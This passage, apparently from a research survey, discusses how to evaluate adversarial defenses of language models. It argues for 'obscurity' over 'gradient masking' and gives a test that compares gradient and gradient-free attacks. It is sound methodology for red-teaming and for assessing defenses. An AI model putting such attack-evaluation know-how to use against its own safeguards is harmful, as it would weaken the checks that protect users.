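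Calling the problem gradient masking may lead an evaluator to repair the gradient by approximating a non-differentiable step or averaging over randomness. Schwinn and colleagues argue that these established practices are generally not enough for language models. Nasr and colleagues think evaluating language model defenses is more like computer security, where experts design an attack for each system, than like research on image classifiers.

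Uesato and colleagues use "obscurity" for the gap between a model's true risk and the risk that an attack measures. The term fits the language model results better than "gradient masking" because it covers gaps caused by fixed prompts, weak searches or poor stand-in losses, whether or not the gradient is at fault. "Gradient masking" is best kept for cases where the defense itself made the gradient less useful.

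An evaluator can test for gradient masking by running a gradient attack and a gradient-free search, both adapted to the defense, on the same model with and without the defense. If the defense blocks the gradient attack but barely affects the search, it is probably masking the gradient. If both attacks also fail on the undefended model, the evaluator needs better attacks to learn anything about the defense.
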